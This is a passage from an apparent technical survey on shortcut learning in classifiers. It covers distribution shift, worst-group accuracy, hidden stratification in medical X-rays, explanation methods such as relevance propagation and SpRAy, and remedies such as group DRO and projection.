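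On several datasets, models' accuracy on new data plotted against their in-distribution accuracy fell close to a line, and changing a model's size, training time or number of training examples only moved it along that line. Where this holds, a developer can choose the model with the best in-distribution accuracy and expect it to be the best on new data too. *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020) offers an explanation. If a more accurate model gets right nearly everything that a weaker one gets right, the models' in-distribution and new-data accuracies must lie close to a line, unless the shift is large.

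The line also gives a way to separate robustness from general accuracy. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, define a model's effective robustness as

accuracy on new data − accuracy that the line predicts for it.

They illustrate the need for this with two imaginary models. One falls from 80 to 75 percent accuracy on new data and the other from 90 to 76 percent, so the second is still slightly better there. The line in the example above would predict 63.4 percent for the first and 78.3 percent for the second, which makes their effective robustness 11.6 and −2.3 percentage points.

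Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models and found that most methods meant to improve robustness did not help under naturally occurring shifts. Training on larger and more varied data sometimes helped, but usually by only one or two points.

### Why this looked like good news about shortcuts

In Li's two-feature model, the shortcut rule is 90 percent accurate on the training data and 35 percent accurate where the shortcut reverses, while the core rule is 77.5 percent accurate on both. If we plot accuracy on the reversed data against accuracy on the training data, the line through the two rules slopes downwards. If real classifiers often gained accuracy by using shortcuts that fail elsewhere, we would expect plots of many models to slope downwards too, but most of the published ones sloped upwards.

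*Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (2022) found a clear linear relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy on only some tasks. But it found no case where models with higher in-distribution accuracy did worse on new data because they relied more on "spurious features", so it recommends maximising in-distribution accuracy.

An upward line does not rule out a shortcut, because it compares models only with one another. Suppose all the models rely equally on the same shortcut, lose 20 points when it fails, and differ only in how well they use the core feature. The better models will still do better on both the original and the new data, so the line will slope upwards. For the same reason, an effective robustness of zero means only that a model is as robust as the others, which may all rely on the same shortcut.

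The theory behind the line also doesn't cover a shortcut that reverses, because the reversal changes a feature that the classifiers use. Miller and colleagues proved that linear classifiers will lie close to a line if the new data differ from the old in a random direction, unrelated to anything the classifiers have learned.

On some real datasets, models' accuracy on new data does not follow a line when plotted against their in-distribution accuracy. When Miller and colleagues trained models to find tumours in microscope slides and tested them on slides from a new hospital, models with 95 percent in-distribution accuracy scored anywhere from about 50 percent (chance level) to 95 percent. Averaging the results for each type of model over ten training runs did not remove this variation.

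The slope can even be negative. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found this on several datasets and pointed out that researchers who select models by in-distribution accuracy will then miss the ones that do best out of distribution. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that wrong labels combined with irrelevant features can be enough to reverse the slope.

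### Searching for images where the line reverses

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, asked whether an upward line can hide a downward one. Their method, OODSelect, looks for a part of the new data on which the models with higher in-distribution accuracy do worse:

1. Train many different models on the same data and measure their in-distribution accuracy.
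2. Record which of the new examples each model classifies correctly, in a table with a row for each model and a column for each example.
3. Choose how many examples to select, S.
4. Find the S examples for which the correlation between the models' in-distribution accuracy and their accuracy on the selected examples is as low as possible.
5. Measure that correlation again on models that played no part in the search.

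There are far too many possible selections to try them all in step 4. The researchers instead give every example a weight between 0 and 1 and adjust the weights gradually, minimising

correlation + λ × (S − sum of the weights)².

The second term keeps the total weight close to S, and λ sets how strictly it does so.

In one medical test, researchers trained 1,800 models on four collections of chest X-rays to tell whether an image showed any abnormality, then tested them on 71,433 X-rays from a fifth collection, MIMIC-CXR. Across all the new images, the correlation between performance on familiar and new images was about 0.86, so models that did better on the familiar images generally did better on the new ones. On a selected 55,000 of the new images, 77 percent of the total, the correlation was −0.60, so models that did better on the familiar images generally did worse. The paper's appendix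 gives −0.46 for a selection of that size, but both figures are negative, and the correlation for a selection of 50,000 images was −0.83.

A model can be more accurate than another overall but less accurate on the group that contains most of the images. Suppose a weaker model is right on 49 of 70 images in one group and 12 of 30 in another, or 61 of 100 overall. A stronger model is right on 46 of the 70 and 24 of the 30, or 70 of 100 overall.

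In this example, the stronger model gets only three fewer images right in the larger group. A correlation measures how consistently accuracy falls as models improve, not by how much, so even a correlation near −1 can occur when the drop is small. Better models also need not do worse on all 50,000 X-rays. If they do much worse than weaker models on 10,000 images and equally well on the other 40,000, their accuracy on the whole selection is still lower.

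The size of such selections varied greatly between datasets. PACS contains pictures of seven kinds of object in four styles. Salaudeen and colleagues trained 2,804 models on its photographs, paintings and cartoons and tested them on its 3,929 sketches. Across all the sketches, the correlation was 0.81. The largest selection with a correlation of −0.3 or lower had only 250 sketches, about 6 percent of the total, and at 750 sketches the correlation had risen to zero. In a dataset of online comments that models classified as toxic or not, the largest such selection was about half of the test set.

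### Could the search have manufactured the result?

A search through enough combinations of images may find one that fits any pattern. Salaudeen and colleagues guarded against this by searching with 60 percent of the models, choosing settings with another 20 percent, and reporting results for the remaining 20 percent. They also ran a version in which the models used for searching and those used for reporting had different designs. The correlations were weaker in that version, but the conclusion was the same.

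They then compared the selected X-rays with random ones and with the ones that models most often misclassified:

| Images | OODSelect | Random | Most often misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −0.93 | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| 10,000 | −0.99 | 0.84 | −0.37 |
| 30,000 | −0.99 | 0.85 | 0.26 |
| 50,000 | −0.83 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 60,000 | −0.02 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

The random selections show that taking fewer images does not reverse the trend. The last column shows that the selected images are not simply the hardest ones. But this comparison is not very informative for small selections, because if every model gets nearly all of the images wrong, their scores differ too little to show any trend.

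PACS is also a useful control. The same search found almost nothing there, even with more models, so it does not produce large reversals on every dataset.

These checks hold out models rather than images, so they show only that new models do poorly on the same X-rays. They don't show that anyone could identify similar X-rays among next month's patients, which a hospital would need to do.

Wrong labels could also explain part of the result, since a better model will disagree with a wrong label more often. But Salaudeen and colleagues also tested general vision-language models, which they had not trained on these collections. Among these models, those that did better on the familiar collections also did better on the selected X-rays, with a correlation of 0.94. If most of the selected images had wrong labels, the better models in this group should have done worse on them too. The problem therefore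 seems to come from something that models learn from the four training collections, as a shortcut would.

The evidence is weaker for some of the other datasets. The researchers say their conclusions stay the same with rank correlation, which limits the influence of a few unusual models. This is true for the X-rays, where the rank correlation for 50,000 images was −0.87. But for 60,000 microscope slides from one hospital, the ordinary correlation was −0.62 and the rank correlation was 0.28. For the 250 sketches, they were −0.30 and 0.35. A few models may have produced the negative correlations in those two cases.

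OODSelect also doesn't identify the shortcut. In the X-ray selection, a reported 68 percent of patients had certain conditions of the lining around the lungs, compared with 61 percent overall. The selection also differed in patients' sex and race and in how many had medical devices. With so many images, even small differences are statistically significant, and none of these differences explains why better models fail.

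### Worst-group accuracy

A developer who suspects a particular shortcut can check more simply whether the average hides poor accuracy in some groups. They divide the test data by each combination of label and shortcut feature, calculate the accuracy in each group, and report the lowest, which is called the worst-group accuracy.

Suppose a classifier looks for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in 10,000 X-rays. Doctors often treat the condition with a chest drain, a tube that is easy to see in the image. The numbers are invented:

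| Group | Images | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, drain | 800 | 760 | 95% |
| Collapsed lung, no drain | 200 | 80 | 40% |
| No collapsed lung, drain | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| No collapsed lung, no drain | 8,900 | 8,610 | 96.7% |
| All | 10,000 | 9,500 | 95% |

The average accuracy is 95 percent, but the worst-group accuracy is 40 percent. The failing group makes up only 2 percent of the images, so even if the classifier missed every patient in it, the average would fall by less than one point. A second classifier that was right 92 percent of the time in every group would have a lower average but be far safer for untreated patients.

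Worst-group accuracy is less reliable when groups are small. Suppose a classifier is 90 percent accurate in each of 20 groups, and the test set has 20 images per group. There is a 59 percent chance that at least one group will score 75 percent or lower by luck. A developer should therefore confirm a low score on new examples from the same group.

Groups can also differ in ways other than the suspected cue. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) warns that a model may seem to do worse for one group of patients only because that group has a different mix of conditions. The study therefore uses the same combination of findings and labels for every demographic group.

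### The patients without chest drains

The chest drain example is based on a real case. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examines a research model trained on the NIH's collection of chest X-rays. The collection's labels say whether a patient has a pneumothorax, but not whether a drain is present, so no one could have calculated a worst-group accuracy from them. The researchers call such unlabelled groups hidden stratification.

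In an error audit, a radiologist reviewed the model's mistakes and noticed that many of the pneumothorax cases it had missed showed no chest drain. The radiologist then labelled the drains in the test set to compare the model's performance on the two groups. The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for pneumothorax with a drain and 0.77 without one. When the model flagged an image with a drain, it was right 90 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for images without one.

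About 80 percent of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had drains, so the overall result mostly reflected the model's performance on patients whom doctors had already treated. The model was least reliable for untreated patients, who most needed a diagnosis because a pneumothorax can be fatal without treatment.

*Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* found the same pattern when it tested CheXNet, a model of this kind, on separate data. CheXNet did poorly on pneumothorax without a drain, whatever the size of the collapse, and improved as the share of patients with drains rose. In *Slicing Through Bias* (2024), models were more confident that an X-ray showed a pneumothorax when a drain was present, whether or not the patient had a pneumothorax. This is more direct evidence that the models used the drain, because a difference in accuracy alone could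 arise if treated patients had larger and more obvious collapses.

Poor performance on one group does not always point to a shortcut. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also had a radiologist label subtypes of hip fracture in advance. A model detected 98.1 percent of fractures overall but only 90.0 percent of subtle ones, probably because subtle fractures are harder to see. In a collection of bone and joint X-rays, the AUC was 0.91 overall and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. The original labels had marked only 60 percent of those cases as abnormal, so the labels were part of the problem.

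### Finding groups without labels

An error audit depends on a person noticing a pattern, and a rare group may produce too few errors to form one. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues therefore tried to automate this step. They grouped test images with the same label into clusters based on the model's internal features, then compared clusters with high and low error rates. For pneumothorax, 17 percent of the images in the high-error cluster had a drain, compared with 84 percent in the low-error cluster. A radiologist comparing the two clusters would probably have noticed this quickly. On the bone and joint X-rays, the clusters did not separate the known subtypes.

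*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) suggests why clustering can fail. Training encourages a network to ignore details that don't help with the label, so small differences in how a machine recorded an image may not appear in the network's internal features. This isn't always true, since the pathology models described earlier kept a strong signature of the medical centre. The paper also notes that grouping the data by recorded facts, such as age or hospital, misses any cause that nobody recorded.

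Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, instead blurs every training image and flags those whose predicted label changes. Kumar assumes that a trained network classifies most of its training images by a shared rule, such as "water means waterbird", and memorises the exceptions one by one. Blurring should be more likely to change the memorised predictions. The method needs two predictions per image and no group labels.

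The test used Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The blur was wide enough to destroy fine detail but left the overall colours and shapes:

| Group | Training images | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 7.3% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 70.7% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 69.6% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 3.5% |

The method flagged images of birds on unusual backgrounds about ten times as often as other images. But ordinary images were so much more common that only 169 of the 462 flagged images came from the two groups with unusual backgrounds.

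Kumar then divided each class into flagged and unflagged images and retrained the network so that it saw all four resulting groups equally often. For comparison, another network had the same treatment with the true groups:

| Training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.8% | 57.3% |
| Balanced with flagged images | 88.9% | 80.8% |
| Balanced with true groups | 92.3% | 85.8% |

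The flagged images gave about four-fifths as much improvement as the true groups. Kumar's method doesn't require researchers to choose when in training to look for exceptions. With earlier methods, researchers look early, before the network has memorised the exceptions, and they usually need some group labels to choose the right moment.

The evidence is still thin because it comes from one dataset and one training run for each row, with no direct comparison with the earlier methods and no test of other amounts of blur. Waterbirds may also suit the method unusually well, because blurring removes much of the bird but leaves a water background recognisable. If a shortcut were made of fine detail, such as compression marks, blurring might remove it, and the labels of the ordinary images could then be the ones that change.

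### Predicting failure without labels from the new setting

All of these methods need labelled data, but at a new hospital a developer may have thousands of X-rays and no diagnoses. Several other methods try to estimate accuracy without labels for the new data. Average Thresholded Confidence learns a confidence threshold on labelled familiar data, then estimates accuracy as the share of new inputs for which the model's confidence is above that threshold. Another method measures how often different models agree.

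Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, tested ten such methods with 1,444 models and 29 sets of new data. For each dataset, they calculated the rank correlation between a method's scores and the models' true accuracy. They counted a method as effective if this exceeded 0.7. In the last three rows below, the new data consist of a single group that tends to do worst, such as waterbirds on land:

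| New data | What changes | Average rank correlation | Effective methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | artificial noise, blur and similar damage | 0.75 | 9 of 10 |
| NICO++ | image backgrounds | 0.71 | 9 of 10 |
| Camelyon17 | hospital that made the slides | 0.19 | 2 of 10 |
| Waterbirds | pairing of bird and background | 0.06 | 1 of 10 |
| CelebA | pairing of hair colour and sex | 0.04 | 0 of 10 |
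| CheXpert | patients' race and sex | −0.25 | 1 of 10 |

The methods handled changed backgrounds in NICO++, but nearly all of them failed on Waterbirds, where the pairing between background and label changed. Some were misleading. One had a rank correlation of −0.96 on Waterbirds, so a developer who trusted it would have chosen almost the worst model. A developer also could not have known which method to use, because the only one that worked there, with a correlation of 0.83, scored −0.75 on CheXpert.

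Yu and colleagues suggest that overconfidence is responsible. A model that has learned to associate blond hair with women may confidently label a blond man as not blond, so his photograph raises the estimated accuracy while lowering the actual accuracy. To check whether using a single group was enough to cause the failure, they tried five methods on each of the seven PACS categories separately. The average correlation was between 0.64 and 0.79, so small groups without a strong shortcut did not cause the same failure.

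Li's model shows why no method can solve this problem in general. In the training data, the core feature and the shortcut agree in 72 percent of inputs. When the shortcut's correlation with the label changes from 0.80 to −0.30, they agree in only about 42 percent. A developer could notice this change without labels. But the same change would occur if the shortcut's correlation had stayed at 0.80 and the core feature's had fallen from 0.55 to about −0.21. The unlabelled inputs would look identical in both cases, but the shortcut rule would be right 35 percent of the time in the first and 90 percent in the second.

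Labelling just 100 examples would settle the question, because the estimate of the shortcut rule's accuracy would typically be within about 9 points of 35 percent in the first case, far from 90 percent. Labels from other new sources also help. *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* found that accuracy on one set of new data predicted accuracy on another better than any measure from familiar data did.

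### Inputs with the shortcut look familiar

Some systems try to detect unfamiliar inputs and pass them to a person instead of classifying them. This works less well when the unfamiliar input contains a shortcut. Ming, Yin and Li (2021), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained networks on Waterbirds and then showed them pictures without birds. Some were land or water scenes like the training backgrounds, and others were unrelated, such as photographs of house numbers.

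They set the detector to accept 95 percent of familiar images and measured how many of the birdless pictures it also accepted:

| Training birds on their usual background | Land and water scenes accepted | House numbers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 59.9% | 15.3% |
| 70% | 74.2% | 25.5% |
| 90% | 74.4% | 43.9% |

The detector accepted far more of the scenes than of the house numbers, and its errors increased as the background became a better predictor of the label. The increase for scenes is uncertain, because results varied by about 12 points across the four training runs, but Ming and colleagues found similar trends on other datasets. The networks classified 93.9 percent of the empty water scenes as waterbirds, which suggests that the background was responsible.

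Better detectors helped mainly with the easy cases. When 70 percent of the training birds were on their usual background, a detector that measures distance in the network's internal features accepted less than 1 percent of the unrelated pictures but 69 percent of the land and water scenes.

A waterbird on land is even harder to recognise as unfamiliar, because the network has seen many waterbirds and many land backgrounds, and only the combination is unusual. Salaudeen and colleagues tried to find the images that better models get wrong by choosing those that looked least like the training data. Better models often still did better on these images, sometimes more clearly than on randomly chosen ones.

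## Can explanation methods show which feature a classifier uses?

An edit tests one cue at a time, and the developer has to think of the cue first. Explanation methods start from the trained classifier instead and are meant to show what its predictions depend on. The best-known type of explanation is an attribution map, which gives each pixel of an image or each word of a text a number for how much it contributed to the classifier's score.

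### How to compute an attribution map

It is easy to see which features a linear classifier uses, because its score is a sum of weights times feature values. If the score for "horse" is 2 × tag + 0.5 × mane, and both features equal 1, the tag contributes 2 of the 2.5 points.

A deep network has many layers between the pixels and the score. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the score and passes it back one layer at a time. Each neuron's share goes to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

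Rᵢ = sum over j of (zᵢⱼ ÷ total input to j) × Rⱼ.

Rⱼ is the share of the score assigned to neuron j in the later layer, and zᵢⱼ is what neuron i in the earlier layer contributed to j. Suppose a score of 8 comes from two neurons with shares of 6 and 2. Two pixels contributed 2 and 1 to the first neuron, and 1 and 3 to the second. The first pixel gets 6 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/4 = 4.5, and the second gets 6 × 1/3 + 2 × 3/4 = 3.5. The pixels' shares still add up to 8, and a program can display them as a heatmap over the image.

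Other methods use the gradient, which measures how much the score would change if a pixel changed slightly.

### The horse classifier that relied on a copyright tag

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, used relevance propagation to compare a deep network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older design based on statistics of small image patches. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions. Both classifiers were research models that recognised 20 kinds of object in PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. They were almost equally good at finding horses, with average precision, a measure of ranking, of 81.6 percent for the deep network and 80.5 percent for the Fisher vector classifier.

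The network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, while the older model's highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. Apparently nobody had noticed, although researchers had used the collection as a benchmark for years.

The researchers then removed the tag from a horse picture. The older model no longer recognised the horse, but the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the older model labelled it "horse".

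People had found the tag by looking at individual maps, which takes too long for a large dataset. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which sorts the maps into groups:

1. Compute a map for every image of interest.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size.
3. Link each map to the ones most similar to it, and find groups with many links inside them and few between them.
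4. Have a person inspect the groups.

SpRAy estimates the number of groups from the matrix L = D − W, where W records which maps are linked and D records how many links each map has. L has one zero eigenvalue for each completely separate group. Real groups overlap a little, so the researchers count the eigenvalues close to zero before the first large jump.

SpRAy sorted the older model's horse maps into four groups. One highlighted horses and riders, and another highlighted hurdles and other signs of a riding competition. The other two highlighted the tag, one in upright pictures and the other in wide ones.

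SpRAy also revealed a shortcut in the deep network, which had seemed sound. The network accepted only square images, so the researchers filled the empty space by repeating the edge pixels. In aeroplane pictures this usually produced a plain blue strip, which the network learned to use. The researchers had missed this when inspecting maps for all 20 classes by hand. Changing how they filled the space strongly affected the network's output.

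*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) adapted SpRAy to larger datasets by plotting the maps as points in two dimensions, so people can see the groups. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) used methods based on relevance propagation to show that shortcuts are also widespread in models trained without labels, and many classifiers are built on such models.

### A test with planted shortcuts

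We can't tell from these successes how often explanation methods miss a shortcut. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) set out to measure this by planting shortcuts in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They gave one class in each dataset a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background.

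They checked whether each model had learned the shortcut by adding it to images the model had assigned to other classes. A model counted as relying on the shortcut if more than 85 percent of these images switched to the shortcut's class, and as normal if fewer than 10 percent switched for each of the three cues.

They then compared attribution maps, using a similarity score that is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. The table gives the results for the tag with two of the four mapping methods. The "ideal" map highlights only the tag:

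| Task and method | Shortcut model, tagged images: match with ideal map | Normal model, tagged images: match with ideal map | Untagged images: similarity of the two models' maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays, gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| Hand X-rays, guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Knee X-rays, gradient | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Knee X-rays, guided backpropagation | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
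| Dogs, gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Dogs, guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.64 |

The maps highlighted the tag almost as much when the model did not rely on it as when it did. With the gradient method on dogs, they highlighted it slightly more when the model did not rely on it. A developer who saw the tag highlighted could therefore easily conclude that a sound model was relying on it.

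The last column represents a developer who doesn't know about the tag and looks only at images without it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps give no clear warning in this case. The evidence is weaker for the gradient method, because they describe scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as only weak similarity. The two models' maps did differ, but a developer seldom has a normal model to compare against, and an untagged image has no tag to highlight. None of the mapping methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it.

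They also tested a concept method, TCAV. The user supplies example images of a concept, such as the tag, and TCAV finds the direction in the network's activations that separates them from other images. It then measures whether a small step in that direction raises the score for a class. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but it missed the blur. It produced fewer false alarms than the maps. When the researchers tested only medically relevant concepts, the results for the normal and shortcut models did not differ significantly.

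In a separate study, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, rated whether they would recommend a dog classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned some of them about possible shortcuts. These are the median ratings:

| Explanation | No warning, normal model | No warning, shortcut model | Warning, normal model | Warning, shortcut model |
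|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution map (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the shortcut model. The maps helped somewhat, since people who saw them rated the shortcut model a point lower than the normal one. But a rating of 3 is the middle of the scale, and a developer who is unsure might still release the model.

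*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion. It proposes a different way to evaluate explanation methods and argues that some may detect unknown shortcuts.

Lapuschkin and colleagues had an easier task in one respect, because they looked at pictures that contained the tag. If a fifth of the horse pictures have the tag, a random sample of ten will include at least one tagged picture 89 percent of the time. A developer can get the same advantage by computing maps for the training data, as SpRAy does, but this doesn't prevent false alarms or reveal cues like the blur.

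### Location is not the same as the feature

An attribution map shows where in an image a classifier is responding, so it can't distinguish between features that share a location. For example, the glaucoma networks that seemed to respond to optic disc size would have produced reassuring maps centred on the disc. Other cues, such as noise, texture or a scanner's signature, are spread over the whole image. In the pneumonia data from Mount Sinai and the NIH, a network could identify the hospital from most regions of an X-ray, so no single bright spot on a map would have revealed that shortcut.

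Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested how well SpRAy handles different kinds of cue. They trained networks on five image datasets with known shortcuts and used SpRAy to sort the images by whether they contained the cue. For most datasets, they limited the training and validation data to 1,000 images, with ten in each of the rarest groups.

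SpRAy worked well when the shortcut was the brightness of the background behind a coloured square. Between 82 and 100 percent of the images it placed in each group belonged there. For microscope images of ovarian follicles, where size was the shortcut and the number of cell layers was the core feature, the figures were 63 to 97 percent. SpRAy did much worse with a watermark that appeared in every photograph at varying opacity. In one version of that dataset, only 6 of the 30 images it placed in a rare group belonged there, and in the other it produced no usable groups. It also failed when a person's gender was the shortcut for hair colour.

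These results probably overstate what a developer could do without knowing the cue in advance. Delzer and Bender knew which cue they were looking for and tried many settings. Even then, automatic grouping rarely worked, so they usually had to draw the boundaries between groups by hand. SpRAy might do better on larger datasets, which would give it more examples of each rare group.

SpRAy also found cues that the researchers had not planned. In slides of lymph-node tissue, where they were looking for colour differences between two hospitals, it separated images with a black bar across them. The bar appeared only in healthy samples. In the hair-colour data, it often grouped photographs by background colour. Delzer and Bender did not test whether the networks relied on either cue.

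### Concepts and sparse features inside the model

TCAV can only test concepts that someone has listed. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) try to find unlisted concepts too. For each neuron, they collect the image patches that activate it most and convert them into embeddings with CLIP, a model that places images and text in a shared space. They can then compare the average embedding with written descriptions. The developer lists valid and spurious concepts, and SemanticLens marks neurons that match neither list as unexpected. The researchers applied the method to a melanoma classifier and compared its neurons with a checklist that doctors use.

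A single neuron may respond to several unrelated things, so other researchers use sparse autoencoders to split activations into simpler features. Fomin's retention metric flags such features when their weight depends on one dataset. *Position* (2025) argues that sparse autoencoders are most useful for discovering unknown concepts, including shortcuts, even if simpler methods are better for acting on known ones.

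In *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, Chen, Li and Peng (2026) automated the search using cross-layer transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but also show how features in earlier layers feed into later ones. Their program flags a feature if it strongly influences a class but rarely appears in pictures of that class. In a network trained on ImageNet, it flagged graffiti for "freight car" and bird feeders for "hummingbird".

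There is good evidence that the features with the largest weights in a classifier affect its predictions. When Chen and colleagues replaced the ten most important features for a class with their average values, CLIP's accuracy fell from 60 to 22 percent, while replacing random features did not reduce it. But earlier work had already found both the graffiti and the bird feeders, so these examples don't show that the method can find new shortcuts. The rule also misses common shortcuts. Grass appears in most pictures of cows, so a network that relied on grass would seem to be using a legitimate feature.

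### Testing the suspect

In all these cases, the explanation suggests a feature the classifier may use, and the developer must still change the input or the data to test whether the classifier relies on it. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) combine the two steps for text in *UNMASK*. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false for any text. The researchers use statistical tests to keep the patterns that predict a label in two separate parts of the data. Another language model then edits examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct label, and the researchers measure whether the classifier's probability for the associated label falls.

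Ten patterns passed the statistical tests on MNLI, the sentence pairs that McCoy and colleagues used to train BERT. The edits confirmed that BERT relied on nine of them and that RoBERTa, a similar model trained on the same data, relied on six. One pattern paired "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis. The odds of a contradiction were ten times as high when this pattern was present, but the edits did not confirm that either model relied on it. On film reviews, the edits confirmed none of the 13 patterns tested.

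The researchers checked 100 of the edits, and 94 left the correct label unchanged. But one edit often removed several patterns at once, so the effect of each may be smaller than it appears. The method also misses anything that a short program can't detect, such as a writer's style. Most of the confirmed patterns on MNLI were variants of known shortcuts, such as word overlap and negation.

After confirming that a classifier uses a feature, the developer still has to judge whether the feature is a shortcut. On a collection of online comments, the edits confirmed that classifiers used both mentions of identity groups and derogatory language to predict toxicity. Mentions of identity groups are a shortcut, but derogatory language is part of what "toxic" means.

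The right intervention depends on whether the cue is confined to one part of the image. If it is, the developer can remove it, paste it into images of another class, and compare the effect with that of random patches of the same size, as DeGrave and colleagues did with X-ray markers. If the cue affects the whole image, the developer has to change the whole image, as Grommelt and colleagues did when they applied extra JPEG compression to genuine portraits.

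If the edit has no effect, the explanation may be wrong that the classifier uses the cue, or the classifier may be using another cue in place of the missing one, as the VPN classifier did.

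## Once a shortcut is found, can it be removed?

A developer can often weaken a known shortcut, but most methods require labels that show which training examples contain it. Weakening one shortcut can also make a classifier rely more on another.

### Changing the data

The most direct remedy is to collect or process data so that the cue no longer predicts the label, which requires the developer to know what the cue is. Zech and colleagues equalized pneumonia rates in the data from two hospitals, and Grommelt and colleagues matched the compression and size of real and generated images. Both changes improved results on data from unfamiliar sources.

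A developer who can't collect new data can rebalance the existing data. In Li's two-feature example, the shortcut agrees with the label in 9,000 of 10,000 training examples. If the developer keeps only the 1,000 exceptions and a random 1,000 of the rest, 80 percent of the data is lost, but the shortcut rule is now right only half the time. The core rule is still right 77.5 percent of the time, so training selects it.

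Counting each exception nine times keeps all the data and also brings the correlation to zero. But a large network can memorise the exceptions whatever their weight and still use the shortcut for everything else.

Both versions require a group label for every example, which records the class and whether the shortcut is present.

### Training for the worst group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) instead looks for the network weights θ that give

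min over θ of [ max over groups g of L_g(θ) ],

where L_g(θ) is the average loss in group g.

Suppose 1,000 images contain two groups of 490 where the shortcut gives the right label and two groups of 10 where it gives the wrong one. One classifier has a loss of 0.1 in the large groups and 2.0 in the small ones, for an average of 0.138. Another has a loss of 0.3 in every group. The first classifier is better under ordinary training, which minimizes average loss, but the second is better under group DRO, which minimizes the loss of the worst group (0.3 instead of 2.0).

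The usual algorithm trains on all the groups at every step and gives more weight to those with higher past losses, which is more stable than switching to the worst group each time. Memorisation is a problem here too, because once a network has memorised the 20 exceptions, the loss is low in every group and group DRO has no high-loss group to prioritise. Developers therefore combine group DRO with a strong penalty on large network weights and stop training early. They also need group labels for all the training and validation data.

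### Retraining the last layer

The last layer of a network assigns weights to the features that the earlier layers compute. Deep feature reweighting keeps the earlier layers and retrains only the last one, on a set with the same number of examples from each group. It needs group labels only for that set, which ideally contains examples that were not used to train the earlier layers.

The method works only if the network has already learned the core feature and merely gives it too little weight. Some of the networks that Shah and colleagues trained had learned nothing useful from the more complex features, so a new last layer would not have helped.

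### Removing information about the source

Adversarial training adds a second network that tries to identify an example's source from the classifier's internal features. The classifier trains to minimise

label loss − λ × source loss,

so it looks for features that predict the label but leave the second network guessing. The constant λ sets the balance. The developer must know the source of each training example, but not which cue reveals it.

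This can go wrong when the label is more common in some sources than in others. For example, given the pneumonia rates at Mount Sinai and the NIH, about 97 percent of the positive X-rays would come from Mount Sinai if both hospitals contributed the same number of images. Even a classifier that used only signs of pneumonia would then contain a lot of information about the hospital, and removing all of that information would also remove the signs of pneumonia. Balancing the label rates across sources first avoids this conflict.

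Projection removes a cue from a trained network. The developer compares activations with and without the cue, within a single class so that the difference does not include the label, and finds the direction v that separates them. An extra layer then replaces each activation a with

a − (v·a)v + (v·z)v,

where v has length 1 and z is the average activation without the cue. If v = (1, 0), z = (0.5, 1) and a = (3, 2), the result is (0.5, 2). Every input now has the same value along v, so later layers can't use it. If the core feature lies partly in the same direction, that part disappears too, as apparently happened when Fomin tried projection as one of seven remedies.

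### Five methods and eight exceptions

Delzer and Bender compared group DRO, last-layer retraining and projection with two newer methods. One of these, RR-ClArC, trains the network further with a penalty for responding to the shortcut's direction.

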